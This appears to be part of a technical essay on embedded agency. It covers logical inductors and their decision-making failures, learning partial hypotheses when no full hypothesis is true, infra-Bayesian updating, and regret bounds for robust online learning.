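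The obvious way to get decisions from an inductor is to compute the expected reward conditional on each available action and take the action with the highest, but this can lead an agent to choose a worse action. For example, an agent might pull one of two levers every day. The first pays $5 and the second pays $10, but the agent can learn what a lever pays only by pulling it. The market prices "the agent pulls the second lever today" at a tenth of a cent and "the agent pulls it and gets $10" at a hundredth of a cent, which implies a 10% chance of getting $10 if the agent pulls the second lever. If the lever otherwise pays nothing, its expected reward is $1, so the agent pulls the first lever.

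Both sentences then turn out to be false, so both shares are worthless. The two prices were therefore almost exactly right, but their ratio was badly wrong.

A trader who knows the ratio is wrong can sell a share of the first sentence and buy one of the second, for a gain of 0.09 cents. If prices stayed constant, these gains would add up without limit and the market would have to correct the ratio. But the agent never pulls the second lever, so both prices fall toward zero. If they halve each day, trading one share a day earns less than a fifth of a cent in total. Trading more shares means risking about a dollar on each, because no evidence has ruled out that the agent will pull the lever and get nothing. A trader willing to lose $100 could make only about 18 cents in total. The market therefore doesn't have to correct the ratio, and the agent can keep pulling the worse lever forever.

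A bet on an action's outcome is effectively called off whenever the agent doesn't take that action. The matching-pennies players with dogmatic priors had the same problem.

Garrabrant discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent built on a logical inductor may take a $5 note when it could take a $10 note. Its choice can depend on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. Earlier traders have more weight, and one that is wrong about the $10 option may keep its influence if the agent rarely tests that option.

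Exploration helps here, as it did for players with reflective oracles. If the agent pulls the second lever at random once in a thousand days, the price of "the agent pulls it" must stay near a tenth of a cent. Traders can then profit steadily from a wrong ratio, so they will correct it. But exploration can be fatal when some mistakes are irreversible, and it can also mislead the agent. Suppose someone predicts the agent's usual behavior and puts money behind the second lever only if they expect the agent to pull it. An agent that nearly always pulls the first lever finds nothing on its rare random tries. Its estimate for those tries is correct, yet an agent that reliably pulled the second lever would find the money there every time.

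Another problem arises if the agent can work out its own choice. Once the market is certain that the agent will pull the first lever, the price of "it pulls the second" may be exactly zero, so any probability conditional on pulling the second is zero divided by zero. *Logical Induction* sets this probability to 1 by convention for every statement, including statements that contradict each other, which is convenient for proofs but useless for choosing a lever. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasoning about such impossible suppositions as an open problem. They think an inductor's beliefs are probably reasonable before the process rules a supposition out, but they have not proved this.

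Updateless decision theory also requires an agent to choose the policy that looks best before it has made any observations, and then to follow that policy whatever it sees. This matters when others respond to what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes such a case with two inductors, one for an agent and one for a predictor. Both learn a sequence of random bits, but the predictor's inductor is much more powerful and receives the bits much later. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if the agent were given false values for the bits. The agent's reward can therefore depend on how it would respond to a bit value it knows to be false.

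An inductor updates its prices when the process reports a bit, and the agent can't easily set that knowledge aside. It could let an early stage of its inductor choose a policy for all later days, but this would be updateless only in a rather trivial sense. The early stage lacks the mathematics that later stages have learned, so the agent would lose its improved reasoning along with the unwanted observation.

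### The case for building on it anyway

Demski defends logical induction as a theory of rational belief. On this view, a reasoner is rational relative to a class of possible exploiters if none of them can take unlimited advantage of it. The definition doesn't require any particular update rule. Someone who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a firmer opinion may be reasonable, even if they can't point to any new evidence. A strict Bayesian has trouble describing this, while a logical inductor changes its prices just by thinking for longer.

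Kosoy replies by asking why an agent should care about traders that its environment doesn't contain. She thinks beliefs matter because they help an agent get what it wants, so the standards for good beliefs should come from standards for good action. Demski accepts that this is a weakness, and would like a formal link between resistance to traders and practical success. His main argument for the criterion is that so many desirable properties follow from this single condition. I find Kosoy's view more convincing for actions, because in the lever example no trader can exploit the agent and it still does badly every day.

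Demski also responds to the complaint about dates, arguing that if an agent can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, no theory can require it to get a particular decision right, and we can ask only that it improve over time. This seems correct, but it helps only if the agent survives its early mistakes, as Demski allows, and it doesn't explain why the improvement should come without any useful rate.

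Kosoy and Demski also disagree about which goals a theory of rationality should cover. Consider an agent whose only goal is that someone press a button at some point, with no deadline. It could put off pressing the button every day and never do it. Demski has sketched an argument that an agent using conditional prices would eventually press it. If it never did, the market would retain some probability that the button stays unpressed forever, and pressing it today would eventually look better than waiting. Kosoy would like to see a rigorous theorem, and is skeptical that a theory of rationality should include such open-ended goals. Demski suspects that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, perhaps a market that quotes separate prices for buying and selling, and he doesn't claim that logical induction is better in every respect.

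Several researchers have tried to turn logical inductors into decision makers. Benson-Tilsen described an agent that trains an inductor on the actions it takes, and showed that the inductor's prices satisfy a version of the criterion against traders who see those actions. He called this a natural baseline but said it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", meaning false beliefs about untaken actions that keep the agent from taking them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski judged the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided that some mathematics works out. The post offers research problems for others to take up, and Demski had not yet written up the more formal results.

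Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, come closer to an answer by applying the idea directly to choices. Their agent faces a long series of decision problems, with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent in their sense tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised rewards. This deals with the lever problem, because the agent will test a hypothesis that recommends the second lever and promises $10. They prove, for example, that such agents learn to value lotteries based on unpredictable digits at their expected reward. The requirement is still asymptotic, though, and an agent can meet it only if no test ruins its ability to keep testing.

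A series of essays begun in 2026 instead attempts a descriptive theory of embedded agency built on logical induction. It starts from the fact that inductors learn accurate beliefs about their own beliefs. If a predictor's beliefs control a machine, some of them come true because the predictor holds them, and the author proposes that these beliefs are the predictor's actions. Goals are then likely outcomes that depend on such beliefs. So far this is a research plan with informal definitions and no new theorems. The author acknowledges that the definition of an action also covers things that intuitively aren't actions. It is also awkward that, if choice is just uncertainty about what one will do, an inductor has less and less choice as its beliefs settle.

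The essay acknowledges that the algorithm must eventually simulate every efficient trader, because ignoring even one that earns very slowly could leave the market open to exploitation, and that no good approximation is known. The essay also calls it absurd that an inductor must get the n-th binary digit of π right by day n, when a sensible reasoner would assign each value probability one half. This objection seems weaker to me, since the trader who enforces the correct price has had time to compute the digit.

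The proposal's treatment of the five-and-ten problem shows how far it is from Kosoy's concerns. If the order of the traders makes an agent take $5 over $10 every time, the author suggests describing the agent as preferring the $5. That may be a reasonable way to describe an agent found in the world, but it doesn't help someone designing an agent to earn as much as possible, because the agent still loses $5 a day.

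## Learning a true constraint when no full hypothesis is true

Traders in a logical inductor can bet on a single regularity. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) builds a theory of prediction on this idea. It introduces partial hypotheses, which are convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A partial hypothesis is true if it contains the distribution that generates the observations. An ordinary hypothesis is a partial hypothesis with one member.

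In the sequence on which the two-coin learner failed, every even bit is 0 and the odd bits follow no pattern the learner can model. The partial hypothesis "every even bit is 0" contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. In one member the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in another they are the binary digits of π, and in a third an adversary picks each odd bit after seeing the learner's forecast. The partial hypothesis is therefore true whatever process produces the odd bits, even if no program could describe that process. It assigns no probabilities to its members, so the uncertainty about the odd bits is Knightian.

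A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins for each toss, one with a 0.2 chance of landing 1 and the other with a 0.8 chance. If they pick at random with equal probability, the results look exactly like a fair coin's. The set of possible chances must therefore include 0.5 and every other value between 0.2 and 0.8.

Partial hypotheses can also constrain probabilities without fixing any outcome. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations, each with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This is true of any process if the learner observes it through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

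### A forecaster that no gambler can beat

The two-coin learner gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 0, so it would charge 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 0. As long as the constraint is true, a gambler who stakes everything on 0 never loses and turns each dollar into $1.25 on every even bit. The gambler has about 87 times the starting money after 20 bets, and about 4.9 billion times after 100. A forecaster can keep this profit bounded only by raising the ticket's price to a dollar quickly enough that the gains stop compounding.

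Kosoy's proof generalizes this example to any countable family of partial hypotheses. Each hypothesis gets one gambler for each margin of error, and that gambler bets only when the forecast is further from the hypothesis than its margin. Because the hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, any forecast outside it gives some payoff a lower expected value than every distribution in the set does. The gambler buys that payoff at the forecaster's price, so its expected profit is positive whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

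Staking everything is safe only for a rule without exceptions. If the constraint were that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.9, the first 1 would bankrupt the gambler. If it instead staked half its money each time at the 80-cent price, it would multiply its wealth by 1.125 after each 0 and by 0.5 after each 1. With 90% of the even bits equal to 0, its money would double about every 19 bets. Kosoy's gamblers are cautious in a similar way. Their expected profit is always at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and they place a new bet only when the earlier ones are nearly settled. If such a gambler's hypothesis is true, then with probability one it never goes infinitely into debt, and if the total it stakes grows without limit, its profit is also unlimited.

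As in the logical induction algorithm, the forecaster combines all the gamblers into one and chooses forecasts against which this combined gambler cannot gain. This keeps each gambler's profit bounded. A gambler with a true hypothesis therefore stakes only a finite amount in total, so any excess of the forecast's distance from the hypothesis over the gambler's margin shrinks to zero. Since there is a gambler for every margin, the distance itself goes to zero.

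By the theorem, the forecasts converge with probability one to every true partial hypothesis in the family, even when several are true of the same environment. The family must be countable, and the possible observations at each step must form a compact space, as any finite set does. Each history must also have a convex set of distributions over what follows that contains the true distribution, and these sets must together satisfy a closure condition. When there are finitely many possible observations, a smallest suitable choice of these sets always exists. The environment can have any amount of computing power and can even respond to the forecasts.

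Distance here means the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, which compares the expected values that two distributions give to the same payoff. It is the largest difference over all payoffs that are bounded in size and vary gradually between similar sequences. Two sequences are similar if they first differ a long way in, so without an adjustment, any two forecasts that agreed about a long past would count as close, and the theorem would be trivial. Kosoy rescales the metric at each step, for example by putting sequences that first differ k places ahead of the present at a distance of 2^−k. If each bit in an odd position repeats the one before it, the forecaster's probability that a pair will match tends to one for pairs any fixed number of steps ahead. The theorem doesn't guarantee the stronger convergence that Bayesian learners with a true hypothesis get, in which the forecaster becomes sure that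 all future pairs will match.

The theorem also has no rate, and Kosoy leaves aside what the forecaster would cost to compute.

Online learning researchers had already dealt with simple cases in which the learner forecasts only the next bit. Kosoy points to their work on "sleeping experts", forecasters that have an opinion only in some rounds. Suppose the two-coin learner has settled on the 0.2 coin, and we then add an expert with a thousandth of the total weight. The expert's only opinion is that even bits are 0. On odd bits it copies the combined forecast, so those bits don't affect its weight. Each even bit multiplies its odds against the coin by 1.25, which brings them to about 1 to 1 after 31 even bits and about 1,000 to 1 after 62. A program can easily run this learner. Its hypotheses are ordinary probability distributions, and neither describes the odd bits correctly.

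### What Bayesian theory offers when every hypothesis is false

Statisticians have also studied ordinary Bayesian updating without realizability. Berk showed in the 1960s that, for independent, identically distributed data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) extended this to data with complicated dependence over time. Each hypothesis has a divergence rate, roughly its extra log loss per observation compared with the true distribution. Under Shalizi's conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest rate, and the weight on the others declines exponentially.

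In the two-coin example, the 0.2 coin loses about 0.57 per bit and the 0.6 coin about 0.81. Over 40 bits, the gap of 0.245 per bit gives the 18,000-to-1 odds in favor of the 0.2 coin. So the learner finds the least bad of its full descriptions, as the theorem describes. But the theorem doesn't help it pick out the part of the sequence that it could predict perfectly.

The main condition is that each hypothesis's log-likelihood per observation, relative to the truth, converges. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, called this an ergodicity assumption and wrote that they had found no better result for passive Bayesian inference outside realizability. Gelb's sequence of ever-longer runs of heads and tails violates the assumption because the share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The average log-likelihood of a biased coin therefore never converges,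 and neither do the learner's beliefs.

Shalizi also requires the prior to suit the process that generates the data, and doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence, at least with the paper's methods. A learner that doesn't know what kind of world it is in can't check in advance whether its prior is suitable. Kosoy's theorem doesn't require this match, only that one of the listed constraints is true.

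Bayesian updating may not even make the best use of false hypotheses. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) considers learners that give each new observation a small constant weight. Their beliefs never converge, but as the weight shrinks, they spend nearly all their time close to the best mixture of the hypotheses. With the two coins, a mixture of 7/8 and 1/8 would forecast a 25% chance of a 1, the true overall share, whereas the Bayesian learner settles on 20%, though neither forecast captures the even bits.

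### Solomonoff induction on selected bits

Solomonoff induction has a much richer hypothesis class than two coins, and if normalized it does learn a computable rule for selected bits. In their proof, Lattimore and colleagues consider programs that reproduce the history and then break the rule. Such a program's output can be cut off at the first violation, so the program can serve as a description of a finite string, including where it ends. Along any infinite sequence, such descriptions' share of the total weight tends to zero. Lattimore and colleagues took this last fact from an unpublished theorem by other mathematicians, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since proved convergence in a different way, for rules that a program can check on every string.

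The unnormalized version's probability for the wrong bit is never higher than the normalized version's, so it too goes to zero. Lattimore and colleagues note that one can still use the unnormalized version to predict, although its probabilities don't converge to one.

How fast the predictor learns is a more serious problem. For a fixed rule, Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the total error on the rule-governed bits grows no faster than roughly the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length. But their bound is exponential in the length of the rule's program, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound holds.

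The total can also be infinite. As the odd bits arrive, the predictor gives each future even bit some probability of being 0, and for some choices of odd bits the product of these probabilities is zero, however late the multiplication starts. The predictor grows ever more confident that the next even bit is 0, but in this sense it always predicts an eventual exception. Such sequences are uncomputable, and every computable distribution gives the set of them probability zero.

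The problem disappears if the predictor is told from the start which bits it has to predict. It can then treat the odd bits as inputs and use hypotheses that specify only how the even bits depend on them. For a rule with a k-bit program, the total error is at most about 0.69k plus a constant. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs in the same way. But a predictor that has not yet found the regular part of its observations can't divide them in advance.

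### A Bayesian mixture that learns constraints

In August 2026, Kusum showed that a Bayesian mixture over all programs with access to a reflective oracle can learn a broad class of partial hypotheses without prior information about which bits matter. A constraint consists of two computable functions that give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1, given each possible history. For "every even-numbered bit is 0", both bounds are 0 before an even bit, while the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1 before an odd bit.

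Let d be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the permitted interval, so that d is zero whenever the forecast is inside. If the true distribution satisfies the constraint, the expected sum of d² over the whole infinite sequence is at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the constraint. The forecasts therefore converge to the permitted intervals with probability one. If K + C is 100 bits, for example, the sum is at most about 35, and the forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average.

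The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. The copy makes the same forecast if it is inside the interval, and otherwise uses the nearest permitted value. A program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts and therefore the corrected ones, so the copy is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. By dominance, the copy's total advantage over the predictor in log loss is at most (K + C) · ln 2 on every sequence. If the constraint is true, the copy gains an expected advantage of at least 2d² at each step. The sum of these expected gains can't exceed (K + C) · ln 2, which gives the bound.

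The corrected copy plays the same role as Kosoy's gamblers. If the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the constraint requires at least 0.9, a 0 multiplies the ratio of the copy's probability to the predictor's by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A 1 multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. These are the returns of the gambler who stakes half its money. For the rule that every even bit is 0, the copy matches the gambler who stakes everything, and dominance limits that gambler's wealth to 2^(K + C) times its starting money. With K + C at 100 bits, the predictor can give 0 a probability of 0.8 or less on at most 310 even bits. The same inequality keeps the sum of the predictor's errors on the even bits finite, whereas in ordinary Solomonoff induction that sum can be infinite.

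This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because the corrected copy must repeat the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. No ordinary program can compute those forecasts, so the copy may not be in the class, in which case dominance doesn't apply to it. Kusum reads the failure that Lattimore and colleagues found as evidence that dominance over computable sources isn't enough to learn rules on selected bits. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether their positive result extends to rules that give only a probability. Kusum proves that it does for the predictor with a reflective oracle, but the theorem doesn't settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

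Kusum also proves a calibration result that holds on every sequence, whether or not any constraint is true. If the predictor keeps making forecasts between, say, 0.15 and 0.22, then the share of 1s in those rounds approaches that range, with rounds weighted less when their forecasts are near the ends of the range. The two-coin learner fails this test because it always forecasts 0.2 and the share of 1s is 0.25. Calibration is much weaker than learning the constraint, since a learner that always forecast 0.25 would pass without learning anything about the even bits.

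### Does prediction need sets of distributions?

Kosoy objected that Bayesian agents are certain the world has low computational complexity. The predictor with a reflective oracle similarly gives probability one to the odd bits coming from some program with the oracle, which may be false. The theorem shows that even if this belief is false, it does no lasting harm to predictions of the bits that the constraint covers. In Kusum's result, a set of distributions defines what counts as success, but every hypothesis in the mixture is a single distribution. This undercuts the claim that prediction requires set-valued hypotheses, at least for constraints of this form.

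Kosoy's theorem covers more constraints than Kusum's. Any closed convex set of probabilities for one bit is an interval, so Kusum's form is fully general for constraints that apply to each next bit separately. An appendix extends it to bounds on the probability of an event in the next m bits, with an error bound roughly m times as large. But some convex sets link several probabilities. One example is the constraint that the order of the bits makes no difference, so that 01 is always as likely to come next as 10. Kusum's theorem doesn't apply to this constraint, which requires two probabilities to be equal without bounding either.

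Kusum's predictor uses an oracle that no program can compute, but no program can learn every computable constraint using set-valued hypotheses either. For any computable forecaster, the environment that always outputs the bit the forecaster considers less likely follows a computable constraint that the forecaster fails to learn. A computable learner is therefore limited to a smaller family of constraints, whatever kind of hypothesis it uses. The sleeping-experts method is enough for a short list of rules about the next bit. Neither Kosoy's paper nor Kusum's shows which richer families a learner could handle efficiently, which seems to be the most important question for an embedded agent.

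Kusum's result is also only about prediction. The predictor must give a probability for each odd bit, and it doesn't indicate that this probability has less support than its forecasts for the even bits. If it gives the next odd bit a 70% chance of being 1, an agent that maximizes expected reward will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1, even if an adversary is choosing the bit. Calibration prevents steady losses over a long series of equal bets at such prices, but it doesn't protect the agent from one very large bet or from an action that changes what it can observe afterwards.

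## From prediction to action: worst-case choice, updating and regret

An agent whose only hypothesis is that every even bit is 0 assigns no probabilities to the odd bits, so it can't calculate the expected payoff of a ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent values each option by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the hypothesis. If the agent is buying the ticket, the worst case is that the bit is 0, so it won't pay even one cent. If it is selling the ticket, the worst case is that the bit is 1, so it won't accept less than a dollar. A ticket that pays $1 if the next even bit is 0 is worth exactly a dollar to the agent whether it is buying or selling, because every distribution in the hypothesis gives that outcome probability 1.

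The agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. Across hypotheses it averages, as a Bayesian does. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent has an ordinary prior over partial hypotheses and takes the minimum inside each one. If the hypotheses H₁, H₂, … have prior weights w₁, w₂, …, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

w₁ · (lowest expected reward in H₁) + w₂ · (lowest expected reward in H₂) + …

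Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to "every even bit is 0" and weight 0.1 to "each odd bit is 1 with probability at least one half". The odd-bit ticket is worth nothing under the first hypothesis and 50 cents under the second, so the agent will pay up to 5 cents for it.

How a danger affects an agent's choice depends on whether it has its own hypothesis or is part of every hypothesis. Suppose an agent is choosing between two slot machines and can't rule out a meteor that would destroy everything. If it gives 5% of its prior weight to a separate hypothesis under which anything can happen, both machines have the same worst-case value under that hypothesis, so the agent chooses as if the hypothesis weren't there. But if every hypothesis allows the meteor, the worst case is always the meteor, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better machine.

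Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution. The agent plans against Murphy because the resulting value is a lower bound on expected reward, whichever distribution in the hypothesis is the true one. An agent that planned for the best distribution in the set would have no such guarantee. Murphy is only a device for calculating, and the real environment may be indifferent or even helpful, in which case the agent does better than the lower bound.

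Worst-case valuation also rewards hedging. An agent that knows nothing about a bit values a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1 at $0, and a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 0 at $0, but values the two together at $1. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the pair would be worth the sum of the separate values. Kosoy mentioned on AXRP that economists use similar rules to model risk aversion.

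### What the agent has to remember when it updates

An agent could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it without updating. An agent that revises its beliefs as it goes needs an update rule. Diffractor and Vanessa show that the obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon its own best plan.

In their example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it names the side the coin shows, and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has four possible policies that don't randomize:

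| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" on tails, "heads" on heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" on tails, "tails" on heads | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" on tails, "heads" on heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" on tails, "tails" on heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so updating each separately leaves the agent as uncertain as before about which one it is in. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

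The agent's calculation leaves out what it could have expected if the coin had landed tails. Since it would have said "tails", that branch adds 0.5 (half of 1) in COPY and 0.25 (half of 0.5) in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch also has probability one half, so saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The guaranteed value is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

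The right answer on heads depends on what the agent would have said on tails. If it had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails, the tails branch would have been worth 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. In that case, the agent should say "heads" now, because that guarantees 0.25 while saying "tails" guarantees nothing.

The agent also has to keep track of how well each distribution predicted what it saw. Diffractor and Vanessa consider an observation to which one distribution, P, gives a probability of 0.5 and another, Q, gives 0.01. If the agent updates P and Q separately and rescales each to sum to one, it loses the information that P gave the observation fifty times the probability that Q did. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore leave out the rescaling, so P keeps a total weight of 0.5 and Q keeps 0.01.

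These weights aren't enough by themselves. Suppose that after the observation, action X earns 1 if P is true and 0 if Q is true, while action Y does the opposite. With the weights alone, the worst case is still 0 for both actions. Now suppose the agent would have earned 0.6 on average, under either distribution, if it had observed something else. That branch contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under P and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under Q. Action X is worth 0.8 under P and 0.594 under Q, while Y is worth 0.3 under P and 0.604 under Q. The worst case is now 0.594 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the agent chooses X. Like a Bayesian, it relies on the distribution that predicted the observation well.

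Each distribution in the set therefore becomes a pair: a measure that need not sum to one, and a number for the reward expected on branches that did not happen. Sets of such pairs that meet some further conditions are called infradistributions, and they replace probability distributions in the theory. This extra information makes the agent dynamically consistent. If it prefers one continuation to another after an observation, it also preferred the policy containing that continuation at the start.

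This update requires more information than Bayes' rule, which doesn't depend on how the beliefs will be used. An infra-Bayesian agent also needs its reward function and its plans for situations that never arose, so two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence may update differently because their reward functions differ.

The example also depends on excluding randomized policies. An agent that always says "tails" on tails, and says "heads" on heads with probability 1/4, expects 0.625 in both environments, which beats the guaranteed 0.5. Diffractor and Vanessa leave out these policies because they require a source of random bits that nothing else can read or influence. An agent inside the world may have only a biased or insecure random number generator, or none. Diffractor and Vanessa instead treat randomizing as an action that uses a device in the environment, so a hypothesis can describe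 how far the device can be trusted.

### Environments that predict the agent

Some environments respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in the first of two boxes if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The second box always holds $1,000. The usual hypotheses of reinforcement learning specify only how observations follow from earlier actions and observations, so they can't directly express that the prediction matches the choice. The Nirvana trick uses worst-case reasoning to get this effect. The agent's hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, plus a fictional rule that the agent receives infinite reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong, so a wrong prediction can never be the worst case. The agent therefore compares $1 million for taking one box with $1,000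 for taking both, and takes one. As long as the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees anything that contradicts the fictional rule. In a later version that Kosoy described on AXRP, an empty set of distributions replaces the infinite reward and marks a wrong prediction as impossible. The trick fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Suppose the boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the first only if it expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Murphy can leave the box empty, and the agent then never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

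### Regret against a constraint

An agent that knows its hypotheses can compute a worst-case plan, but a learner has to find out which hypotheses are true while it acts. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a standard for judging such learners. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action, receives an observation and computes a reward between 0 and 1. A partial hypothesis, which they call a model, assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations.

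An environment is consistent with a model if, after every history and for every action, the distribution it uses lies in the model's set for that action. This distribution can vary within the set from step to step, on a schedule, at random, or in response to everything the agent has done so far. A model is true if the real environment is consistent with it.

A model's maximin value, V, is the highest expected reward per round that an agent can secure when the worst distribution in the set follows each action. The agent's regret against the model is the largest value, over all environments consistent with the model, of

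T · V − (the agent's expected total reward).

More than one model can be true at once. Suppose a machine has two levers, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. One model requires the left lever to pay with probability at least 0.4 and leaves the right lever unconstrained. Another requires the right lever to pay with probability at least 0.6 and leaves the left unconstrained. Both models are true of a machine that meets both requirements, and their maximin values are 0.4 and 0.6. If a learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 300 against each model, the first model implies a total reward of at least 3,700 and the second at least 5,700. The learner therefore meets the higher bound without being told which model to use. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, low regret against every model means an average reward close to or above "the most optimistic maximin value" among the true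 ones.

Regret bounds provide a kind of guarantee that logical induction lacks. If "the second lever pays $10" is one of the models, an agent that keeps pulling a $5 lever adds $5 a day to its regret, so a learner with a good regret bound can't do this for long. The bound also applies at a definite time T.

The benchmark is modest, however. If the left lever pays nine times in ten, the learner still only has to earn 0.6 per round, because no model in the class requires the left lever to pay that often. A more demanding benchmark is the best action in hindsight, the usual choice when an adversary controls the environment. Appel and Kosoy reject it because an earlier theorem shows that, for some of the environments they want to cover, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

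Pathak, a reader of Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism, suggested measuring regret against the best policy for the actual environment, and using convex sets only to express uncertainty about which environment that is. The reply was that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. The best policy for betting on the unpredictable odd bits would bet correctly on every bit, and a learner that can't model those bits can't come close to it. The maximin value is only what the learner could guarantee if it knew the constraint.

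### How fast can a learner meet the standard?

Appel and Kosoy's bounds generalize the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from earlier work on interactive learning. In each round, a good learner should either earn a high reward or learn something that separates the remaining models. The coefficient measures the regret that the learner can't avoid when models are too similar for it to tell apart using its chosen actions.

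Similarity between set-valued models is asymmetric. A model under which a lever pays with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 1 allows every probability in a model with a range of 0.6 to 0.8, but not the reverse. An estimate can also fit the true model and still overstate the reward. If the true model's range is 0.4 to 1, an estimate of 0.7 is compatible with it even while the lever is paying at a rate of 0.4. The learner's estimates must therefore come close to satisfying every true model and must not keep overstating the reward. Appel and Kosoy obtain such estimates from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, much as Kosoy's earlier forecaster combined gamblers.

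They apply the theory to tabular robust reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves among a finite number of states and an adversary picks each transition from a permitted set. This is equivalent to a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove that regret is at most of order

H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order H² times the cube root of SAT². Under the new bound, average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples, while under the old one it takes eight times as many. The improvement applies only when T is large, because the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of the two once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, that means 50 episodes if there are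 10 states, but half a billion if there are 100.

These bounds cover how much experience the agent needs, but the algorithm that achieves them is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can have regret proportional to √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm exists for a learner that can see its opponent's actions, but they consider this an unnatural assumption when the opponent stands for everything the learner can't model. This is a serious gap in the case against realizability, because although the theorem allows simpler hypotheses, nobody has yet shown that an embedded agent has enough computing power to run the learning algorithm.

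### Which classes can an agent learn?

Gelb calls a class of partial hypotheses learnable if there is a family of policies whose average regret against each hypothesis approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Gelb shows that if a countable class is learnable, the policies that are optimal for any prior giving every hypothesis positive weight will learn it. This result doesn't determine which classes are learnable.

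David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, describes two broad kinds of learnable hypothesis classes. One consists of hypotheses that apply the same constraints in every round, like those about the levers. The agent can mostly take the action with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.6 for the right lever. After enough pulls, that lever's average will almost certainly be no lower than about 0.6, however Murphy times the good and bad results. The agent switches to another lever only if its average is at least as high, so it can't do much worse than 0.6 overall.

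The other kind allows hidden states that change with the agent's actions. Kosoy proved that such a class is learnable if each hypothesis has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake, whatever Murphy does within the constraint.

Learning fails if a mistake can be permanent. Matolcsi describes two environments in which the first move determines all later outcomes. In one, move X leads to the best possible outcome forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy has low regret in both. Replacing single distributions with sets doesn't help, because each of these environments is also a partial hypothesis with only one member. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust reinforcement learning avoids the problem by dividing time into episodes that each start afresh. The physical world has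 no such resets, and Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to handle such traps.

### Is realizability gone?

All these guarantees still require the real environment to satisfy some hypothesis in the class. Kosoy said on AXRP that if the world lies inside one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. Appel and Kosoy write only that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic".

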